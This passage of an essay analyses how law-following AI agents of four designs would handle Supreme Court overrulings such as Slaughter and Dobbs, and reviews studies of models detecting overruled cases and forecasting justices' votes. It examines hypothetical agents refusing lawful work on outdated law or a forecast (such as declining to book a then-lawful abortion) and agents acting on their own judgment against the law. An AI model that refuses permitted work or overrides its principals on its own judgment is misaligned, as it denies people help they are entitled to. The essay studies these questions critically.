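A careful designer could limit this effect, because many constitutional rulings settle who may decide a question and leave the moral answer open. The majority in *Dobbs* left the morality of abortion to voters and their representatives. An AI that took the decision as evidence that abortion is wrong would misread it. Boeglin recognizes that law often permits several courses of action without recommending one, and suggests that the AI could then look for moral principles behind the legal rules, turn to an ethical theory, or defer to the person it serves. The first approach is the most exposed to an overruling, since a new majority may reject the principle along with the rule.

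Statutes and rulings can also conflict. In *Slaughter*, the Court struck down the removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress had never repealed. An AI built on Nay's approach would have to choose whether to treat Congress's 1914 vote or the Court's 2026 decision as the record of what Americans value. Nay suggests that newer legislation may be more current evidence of public attitudes, but leaves the weighting to future research.

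### May the president dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause?

Imagine that in March 2025 the White House had asked an AI agent to write Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal letter and shut off her access to the FTC's computers. The agent may do only what is lawful, and *Humphrey's Executor* is still in force. Four designs would handle the request differently:

- A fixed-law AI uses the law as it stood when the developer trained it, here January 2025.
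- A precedent-following AI treats a Supreme Court decision that directly governs the question as law until the Supreme Court overrules it.
- A predicting AI asks how the Supreme Court would rule if the case reached it.
- An own-judgment AI reads the Constitution, statutes and cases and reaches its own conclusion.

The table shows how an AI of each design would probably answer if asked whether the president may dismiss a commissioner without cause. The predictions are rough judgments based on what lawyers knew at the time.

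| Date | Event | Fixed-law | Precedent-following | Predicting | Own-judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Trump dismisses Slaughter | No | No | Probably yes | Depends on its method |
| May 22, 2025 | The Court suspends Gwynne Wilcox's reinstatement to the labor board | No | No | More probably yes | Unchanged |
| July 17, 2025 | A trial judge orders Slaughter's reinstatement | No | No | Still probably yes | Unchanged |
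| September 22, 2025 | The Court suspends that order and takes the case | No | No | Very probably yes | Unchanged |
| December 8, 2025 | The justices hear argument | No | No | Very probably yes | Unchanged |
| June 29, 2026 | The Court overrules *Humphrey's Executor* | No | Yes | Yes | Unchanged, unless it treats the ruling as binding |
| June 30, 2026 | The day after | No (out of date) | Yes | Yes | As on June 29 |

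The precedent-following AI changes its answer once, on the day of the ruling. Its conduct could change earlier, because court orders bind the parties even when the general rule stays the same. If it managed the FTC's computer accounts, it would have had to obey an order to restore Slaughter's access for as long as that order was in force. After September 22 it could no longer rely on the order, although *Humphrey's Executor* still formally protected her.

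When a precedent falls, an AI that followed it may turn out to have refused a lawful order. American courts usually treat a constitutional ruling as a statement of what the Constitution already meant. On that view, Slaughter's dismissal was lawful in March 2025, and the AI was wrong to treat it as unlawful. Strict refusal could also keep a precedent from being tested. The Court was able to reconsider *Humphrey's Executor* because a president defied the statute and a commissioner sued. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the president may issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and they ask whether Congress could require AI agents that would sometimes reject them.

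The own-judgment AI's answer depends on how it interprets legal texts. If it reasoned about the laws of 1789 as Chief Justice Roberts did, it would have answered yes all along, and if it reasoned as Justice Sotomayor did, it would have answered no. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the choices designers must make, with originalism and textualism as two of the options. A developer choosing a method for the AI is roughly like a president choosing a justice. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own judgment might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could unsettle the legal order.

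#### A change before any ruling

No justice joined the Court during these fifteen months, so the table cannot show the effect of an appointment. Amy Coney Barrett's arrival in October 2020 offers an example. Four months earlier, in *Seila Law*, only Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch were willing to repudiate *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh did not go that far, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented.

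Suppose a predicting AI was certain of Thomas and Gorsuch, thought each of the other three had a 70 percent chance of voting to overrule, and treated those votes as independent. While Ginsburg held her seat, all three had to agree:

0.7³ = 0.343, or about 34 percent.

If the AI gave Barrett the same 70 percent chance, any three of the four would be enough:

4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.652, or about 65 percent.

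The 70 percent is invented, and real justices influence one another. But the calculation shows how the answer could switch from "probably no" to "probably yes" when the Senate confirmed Barrett, more than five years before the ruling. No statute or precedent had changed, so the other three designs would have given the same answer before and after her confirmation. The majority in *Slaughter* did not need Barrett's vote.

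An AI that predicts the Court's rulings could react before a new justice is confirmed. Ginsburg's death would have changed its estimate, and so would an election that changed control of the Senate. This is a strange way for legal duties to change, because people subject to the law would have no new rule to read and no opinion explaining the change.

If an AI defines law as a prediction of what courts will do, as Oliver Wendell Holmes did before he joined the Supreme Court, the effect of a change in the Court's membership depends on which court the AI predicts. In 2025, an accurate predictor would have expected trial judges to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, because they had to. An AI that predicted the first court to hear a case would therefore have behaved much like the precedent-following AI. Only an AI that predicted the last court to hear it would have reacted to Barrett's appointment.

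Designers could also restrict what the prediction takes into account. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent consider that it could bribe a judge or hide evidence, because these don't affect whether conduct is legal. They compare the agent to a federal court that must predict how a state's highest court would read state law. It would be improper for the federal court to base its prediction on a swing justice's willingness to take bribes. A new justice's known views are a harder case, because they legitimately influence courts' decisions but are not legal reasons. If designers excluded them, the prediction would rest on legal arguments alone, and the predicting AI would come close to using its own judgment.

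O'Keefe suggested a procedure for doubtful cases in an earlier sketch that Boeglin reproduces. The agent would refuse to do anything clearly illegal. If an action might be illegal, the agent would give a human or AI counselor all the relevant facts, get an opinion on the likely legal consequences, and weigh them against the benefit. The choice among the four designs also affects whether an action counts as clearly illegal. In March 2025, Slaughter's dismissal was clearly illegal under the controlling precedent, but only possibly illegal to someone predicting how the Supreme Court would rule.

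### When the answer depends on the state

*Dobbs* removed a federal rule and left abortion to state law, whereas the FTC case replaced one federal rule with another. After *Dobbs*, an AI could not determine what was lawful from Supreme Court decisions alone. If a patient who was ten weeks pregnant had asked an AI agent to book an abortion before the decision, the agent could lawfully have made the appointment in Mississippi or Illinois. A month afterward, it could usually have done so only in Illinois.

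The designs that handled the FTC question badly fail differently after *Dobbs*, so following out-of-date law is not reliably the cautious choice. A fixed-law AI trained in 2021 would have been too strict about dismissing commissioners after *Slaughter*, because the old precedent restricted the president, and too permissive about abortion in Mississippi after *Dobbs*, because the old precedent had restricted the state.

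The predicting AI could have done harm earlier. After Barrett's confirmation, it might have expected the Court to abandon *Roe* and refused to book the appointment in 2021. But women in Mississippi still had the right to an abortion then, and every court in the country was bound to respect it. The AI would have denied that right because of a forecast. This is a strong reason to prefer controlling precedent when acting on a prediction would take away someone's existing protection.

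An AI that defers to state law must also determine which state's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including where the AI operates, where its servers, developer or user are located, and where anyone affected by its actions lives. For example, an agent with servers in Virginia could be helping a patient in Mississippi arrange a visit to a clinic in Illinois. Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data, legal agreements and regularly updated databases of local law to identify the right rules, but no database can settle a case in which two states both claim authority. The agent would also have to follow state courts, whose rulings can change with their membership too, as South Carolina's did in 2023.

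Differences between state abortion laws are a bigger problem for an AI that takes its values from law than for one that is only constrained by it. A constrained AI can book an abortion appointment in one state and decline in another without any view on abortion, as a traveling lawyer would. A value-learning AI might conclude that the same act was acceptable in Illinois and wrong in Mississippi. Boeglin considers it a strength that developers could tune systems to local law and culture, but finds it concerning that an AI might absorb the values of countries that discriminate by race or sex. State abortion laws pose a milder version of this problem within one country.

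### What "lawful" meant in OpenAI's Pentagon contract

A dispute in March 2026 showed that even when people agree an AI should obey the law, it can matter which version of the law they mean. At the end of February OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused similar terms because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons even if the law allowed them. Critics asked what would protect Americans if the government changed the law. OpenAI said the contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. Critics doubted that the published wording did this. In March OpenAI announced additional language, citing the Fourth Amendment and two statutes, against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

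If "lawful" means lawful at signing, the contract works like the fixed-law AI. If it means lawful at the time of use, the limits change with each new statute and each overruling. Naming a law does not settle which meaning applies. The Fourth Amendment has had the same words since 1791, but the justices decide which searches it forbids, and a new majority could allow a form of surveillance that an earlier one prohibited. To fix the limit completely, a contract would have to refer to the amendment as the Supreme Court had interpreted it as of a particular date.

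A contract could also apply both tests and allow only uses that were lawful at signing and are still lawful when the government uses the system. This would protect against new permissions while respecting new prohibitions, but the list of permitted uses could only shrink over time. An AI agent under the same rule would still refuse to help dismiss an FTC commissioner today, because the dismissal would have been unlawful when the developer trained the agent. The rule may be acceptable for domestic surveillance, where the parties want a firm limit, but it would be a poor one for an agent's ordinary work.

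### Instability and unjust rulings

Most fields of law are stable enough to answer the objection that an AI following current law would have to change its rules too often. The Supreme Court rarely overrules itself, and Boeglin cites federal figures showing that courts of appeals affirm more than 90 percent of trial court decisions. Lawyers agree on most legal questions far more than philosophers agree on ethical ones. The affirmance figures include many easy cases, though, and the few precedents that fall can affect millions of people.

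The speed of the change is a more serious difficulty. When the Court overrules a precedent, human officials learn about it, ask for advice and adjust at different rates. A developer could update every copy of an AI system overnight, or might update only part of the system. Kolt and colleagues note that developers can add new law to a model's instructions or to a database it consults faster and more cheaply than they can retrain it. A model could then have *Humphrey's Executor* in its training and *Slaughter* in its database, and give different answers depending on whether it looked the question up. The law the system is supposed to follow may update automatically, but engineers still have to update the system and its tests.

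Another objection is that a ruling may be current law and still be seriously unjust. An AI that had learned its values from the law in 1900 would have learned from *Plessy* that racial segregation was acceptable. Boeglin replies that if the law is flawed, people should reform it for everyone instead of giving AI a different set of rules. This defends law as a constraint better than it defends law as a source of values, because someone who obeys an unjust law while campaigning to change it must have a standard that does not come from that law.

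Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned AI will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find it harder to say what an AI should do about a tax law that mainly harms a group with little political power. An AI that could choose which laws to obey might undermine the equal application of the law, but errors might last longer if it never resisted the law or challenged an established interpretation.

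*Barnette* reached the Court because families refused to comply with the flag salute, and *Dobbs* because Mississippi passed a law that conflicted with *Roe*. An agent that treated any conflict with precedent as forbidden would have refused to help the families or Mississippi bring their cases. Designers can avoid this by distinguishing between arguing against a precedent and violating it. The legal profession's rules already do this by allowing lawyers to argue in good faith for the reversal of existing law. This distinction would let an AI help with the lawsuit in each case, but not with a child's refusal to salute. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, but leave open how much an AI should take part in.

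### Pressure on the courts

If many AI agents obeyed the courts exactly, judges would have more power over daily life, and more people would have a reason to influence them. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one trial judge changing how every law-following AI in the country interprets the law. That judge's unusual opinions would have far greater effects than they do today, and a simple mistake could do more harm. The higher stakes would increase the pressure on judges to use their power to steer the agents, even if every judge acted in good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of trial judges from around the country could hear such disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge panels in some election cases, partly because those decisions need unusually high public acceptance.

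The precedent-following design already reduces the danger from a single trial judge, whose opinion does not bind other courts. A court of appeals ruling would change the agents' conduct in several states, and only the Supreme Court could change it everywhere. But random panels would not help at the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally hear each case. If agents did much of the government's work, a 5–4 overruling could redirect them all on the same day. Presidents, senators and companies would then have even more reason to fight over each seat.

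AIs that acted on predictions of future rulings would make these fights worse. A new justice could affect the agents' conduct without hearing a case, and a president could change how the government's own agents behaved by winning a confirmation vote. The predictions might also be partly self-fulfilling. If agents stopped treating a precedent as law, fewer people would rely on it, and the justices would have one less reason to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what an agent may assume about its own influence on how courts decide. Kolt and colleagues see a wider circularity if AI systems also help write statutes and judicial opinions, because the systems would then shape the law that is supposed to control them.

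Supporters of these proposals can answer that someone will have this power anyway. A company that sets its model's values can change the behavior of every copy without a public hearing or written reasons. A judge has to hear both sides and explain the decision, and the losing side can usually appeal. This is a good argument for preferring courts to companies, but it does not reduce the pressure on the courts. One way to reduce that pressure is to make less of an AI's behavior depend on any single ruling.

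### Freezing values, or keeping some outside the law

Developers could fix an AI's values at the start so that judicial appointments would not change them. Nay warns against locking in today's ethics without a trustworthy way to revise them, since almost every past generation held some values that later ones found abominable. Developers also replace their models often, so the fixed values would last only until the next version, when the company's employees, rather than future justices, would decide which values to give it.

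A more limited option is to have the law constrain an AI while the developer gives it a few commitments that do not depend on the law, such as honesty or a refusal to help anyone seize power. An overruling would then change what the AI may lawfully do, but not those commitments. This fits Kolt and colleagues' description of law as a lower bound. They also mention international human rights as a possible standard where national law falls short. No president can change that standard by appointing a justice, though governments and courts disagree about what it requires.

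It is difficult to decide who should choose the commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by developers because people with different politics will distrust the developers' choices. They note that in 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples but drew couples of other races. They also cite research that found AI models express political views closest to the center-left. A long list of company values would raise the same suspicion. A short, published list would be easier to defend, especially if the AI could use it only to decline a task and never to work secretly against the person who gave the order. Officials could still have a human do the work, and voters could see what the AI would refuse.

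An AI with even a few commitments independent of the law would sometimes conflict with the courts. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes and confined them in camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removal policy 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) and did not repudiate that decision until 2018. An AI that deferred entirely to law would have helped compile the lists of families. One with a commitment against imprisoning people for their ancestry would have declined, and its developer would have had to defend that refusal in wartime against the president, Congress and six justices.

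## Whether AI systems can detect and foresee an overruling

An AI that follows controlling precedent has to detect when the Supreme Court overrules it, and an AI that acts on predictions has to foresee the overruling. A language model does not automatically learn about new decisions, so detection is not necessarily the easier task, even though the Court publishes them.

### Why a model can miss an overruling

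A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff. A model whose text ends in 2025 has no information about the decision in *Slaughter* unless someone supplies it. Even when an overruling comes before the cutoff, older material can outweigh it. Courts applied *Chevron* for forty years before one decision ended it, so the training text of a model that learned from their opinions includes thousands of pages that treat it as good law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) mentions a similar problem with medical questions, which models often answer with outdated information because older literature fills their training data.

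Deleting every overruled case would not solve the problem, because an overruling can leave part of a precedent, or the decisions that relied on it, in force. *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron*'s method but kept the decisions that had used it, and *Payne* overruled only part of *Booth*. The Court can also abandon a precedent without saying so, as some justices think it did with *Grutter*, and then the opinion contains no explicit statement of the overruling for a system to find.

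*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether *Casey*'s undue-burden test for abortion laws still controls in 2026. An answer that presents the test as current law fails, even if it describes the test accurately. Refusing to discuss the subject because it is controversial also fails, since a correct answer is available.

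### Finding the overruled case in an opinion

Early tests were much easier. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks that Guha and colleagues published in 2023, included one in which a model decided whether a single sentence overruled an earlier case. Such sentences often contain the word "overruled" or a similar term, and the task is now mainly of historical interest.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the whole opinion in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* They took 236 pairs of cases from the Constitution Annotated, each consisting of an overruling decision and the precedent or precedents it overruled. The median decision ran to 17,607 words and the longest to 116,455, including concurrences and dissents. Five models received the full text of each overruling decision and did three tasks:

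- Name every case that the decision overruled.
- Answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "true".
- Answer the same question with the cases swapped, so that the right answer was always "false".

| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
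| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The models made three kinds of error when naming overruled cases. Some answers were incomplete, such as one that listed *Gathers* but not *Booth* for *Payne*. Others named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. A few named cases that did not appear in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925 when asked what *Garland v. Washington* had overruled in 1914.

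The two strongest models failed differently when asked to confirm an overruling. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times, but it wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. GPT-5's errors would be more dangerous in an AI that follows precedent, because nothing would prompt the system to check before applying an overruled case.

The high scores on the swapped question are weak evidence of legal understanding, because a model needed only to compare the years. A model that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100 percent.

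GPT-5 named the right cases for 82 percent of the overrulings since 1954, but for only 35 percent of those before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the unfamiliar language and citation habits of older opinions. The models' training data may also have covered famous modern overrulings, so some correct answers may partly reflect memorization. Only 17 pairs of cases came from the earliest period, so each pair changed that period's score by about six percentage points.

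The study covers only overrulings that the Court stated openly, which should be the easiest to detect. But its models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the percentages don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 perform.

### Partial overrulings and missing cases

In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested finer distinctions by giving models the passages in which a court discussed an earlier case and asking how the court had treated it. The best model chose an acceptable label from five broad categories for 79.1 percent of 239 citations, but answering "limited or distinguished" every time would have scored 65 percent. The model identified 70 percent of the 30 precedents that had lost their authority. Earlier studies found that commercial citators, the human-edited services lawyers use to check whether a case is still good law, also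 missed or mislabeled a substantial share of negative treatment.

Partial overrulings also require a system to identify which passage of a case survives. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma 2026) tested whether models could detect errors introduced into real citations. The models caught at least 93 percent of citations to the wrong case. But when only the page reference was wrong, GPT-5.4 missed 40 percent of the errors in court opinions, even at a high reasoning setting. A model with this weakness might correctly identify *Payne* as overruling *Booth* but miss *Booth*'s surviving ban on relatives telling a jury what sentence they want.

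An overruling can also leave a system without the decision it needs. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested a similar situation with questions that asked which legal holding belonged with a citation. He removed the correct holding from 1,670 of them and added "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Most were small, cheap models running with little reasoning, but companies are likely to use such models to check citations in bulk. Accepting the best model's answer only when a second type of model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

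### Getting a new ruling into the system

Developers can supply new law in four main ways. The times and costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Delay after a ruling | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | Months | Very high | The old opinions are still in the data |
| Train an existing model further | Hours to weeks | Low to high, depending on size | The model may forget older law |
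| Change the system's instructions | Minutes | Almost nothing | There is room for only a few changes |
| Retrieve current law from a database | Until someone adds the ruling | Upkeep and a search for each question | The search or the database may be wrong |

Further training can be quick for a small model; Demir trained one on 10,000 legal questions in about 90 minutes with a single graphics processor. But Prior and colleagues warn that training a model on the newest law can erase its knowledge of older law, which still governs some disputes. They describe a system, LexTempus, that avoids this by leaving the main model unchanged and training small add-on modules as the law changes. LexTempus still cannot use a new rule until developers have trained it on text containing that rule.

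A developer could add a sentence about *Slaughter* to a system's instructions on the day of the ruling. Evidence from China suggests that such instructions help some models more than others. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases decided between 2022 and 2024. China's Civil Code had taken effect in 2021, but older law still governed some of the disputes. The models scored above 70 percent when the new code governed and below 25 percent when older law did. Most could tell the two versions apart and identify the rules for choosing between them, but still applied the new code. On the older-law cases, a hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 14 to 50 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2 percent to between 10 and 13.

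Those models made the opposite mistake from a model with outdated training data. An AI that always applied the latest rule would also misread a contract that adopts the law in force when it was signed.

The best evidence that retrieval helps comes from Germany. Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about statutes that had changed after the models' training cutoff. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email is now enough. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40 percent of the time on its own, which is no better than guessing because many questions had yes-or-no answers. It reached 47 percent with open web search and 83 percent with a database that returned only the law in force on the relevant date. Even with the database, its reasoning was fully correct only about half the time.

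*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, on claims about Supreme Court law, including some that rested on overruled cases. The model judged 68.4 percent of the claims correctly from memory but only 65.6 percent with open web search, which sometimes returned cases of little relevance.

Together these results favor a curated legal database over memory or open search. Such a database is harder to keep current for case law than for statutes, because a statute usually states when it takes effect, whereas someone has to read a new decision to work out which precedents it overruled and how far. For the Supreme Court's explicit overrulings, a developer could do this by hand, since there are only one or two in a typical term. Tracing the effects through thousands of lower-court decisions is much harder. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) calls the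 automatic detection of overturned case law an unresolved research problem. The search tool it describes relies instead on documents that already contain alerts about overturned cases.

### Forecasting the justices' votes

In an experiment on the 2002 term, a model built by Ruger and colleagues correctly predicted 75 percent of the Court's outcomes from six facts about each case, such as which court it came from. Legal experts correctly predicted 59 percent. But the model was built around nine particular justices and could not be used once they began to leave. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) designed the model in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* to keep working as the membership changed. It combined many decision trees, each a series of simple tests on the facts of a case, and predicted every term using only data from earlier terms. For 1816 to 2015,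 it correctly predicted 72 percent of votes and 70 percent of case outcomes.

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict each justice's vote. The training used the main legal issues and each justice's pattern of questions, which Stiglitz extracted from lower-court decisions, briefs and oral argument transcripts from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For a new case, the model gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse the lower court, and a simulation combines these probabilities into one for the case. Stiglitz kept the 2024 term out of training and tested the model on it.

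| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, rerun by Stiglitz | 68% | 75% |
| Always predict "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Human forecasters on a prediction website | 81% | 76% |

Always predicting "reverse" does well because the justices mostly take cases they suspect the lower court got wrong. The term had only 56 cases, so the gap between 82 and 73 percent is five cases. The model correctly predicted only one of the six cases in which the justices unanimously affirmed the lower court. The human forecasters could also wait for later news and commentary, while the model had to make its prediction right after oral argument.

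An AI that acts on predictions needs to know whether the Supreme Court will overrule a precedent, which is different from whether it will reverse a lower court. In *Rodriguez de Quijas*, the Court overruled *Wilko* but affirmed the lower court. In *Dobbs*, six justices voted to reverse but only five voted to overrule *Roe*, so even a perfect forecast of the votes to reverse would not have shown whether the Court would overrule *Roe*.

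Overrulings are also so rare that even an accurate forecaster would raise many false alarms. Epstein and colleagues counted 558 challenges, of which 22 succeeded. A model that identified 82 percent of the precedents that fell and 82 percent of those that survived would correctly flag about 18 precedents and wrongly flag about 96, so only 16 percent of its warnings would come true. A developer could tell the AI to act only on very confident predictions, but it would then miss more of the real overrulings.

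### A justice with no voting record

A forecast based on past votes is least useful when a new justice arrives, which is also when a precedent may be most at risk. If four of the other justices would certainly overrule and four would certainly not, the probability of an overruling equals the probability that the new justice votes for it.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) scores each justice on fourteen tendencies, from −1 to 1, by averaging earlier opinions. When there are no earlier opinions to average, the score is zero. This treats an unknown justice as neutral, although presidents rarely choose neutral nominees.

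A forecaster could instead use the nominee's writings, lower-court rulings, or nominating president. Knowing the president would have improved a forecast about *Roe* for Barrett, whom Trump nominated, but worsened one for Souter, whom George H. W. Bush nominated. Using the previous justice's record would have been a mistake for Barrett, who replaced Ginsburg.

Training a new model each time the Court's membership changes does not work well either. When Stiglitz applied the method from the 2002 experiment using only the two terms since Jackson joined the Court, it predicted 70 percent of cases correctly, fewer than always guessing "reverse" would have. A simplified version trained on terms back to 2010 reached 72 percent.

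A short voting record may be enough to predict some justices' votes. Stiglitz's training data included only two terms of Jackson's votes, yet the model correctly predicted 86 percent of her votes in the test term, the same share as for Sotomayor and a higher share than for any other justice. Jackson's questions at oral argument improved the predictions considerably, but an AI making predictions months before an argument would not have them. No justice has joined the Court since Jackson, so the model has not been tested on a new justice who is missing from its training data.

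Stiglitz also warns that a new member can change how the other justices vote and what their questions mean. The cases may change too, as Mississippi's did when the state asked for more after Barrett joined. A model trained on the earlier Court would have had to predict both her vote and that larger request.
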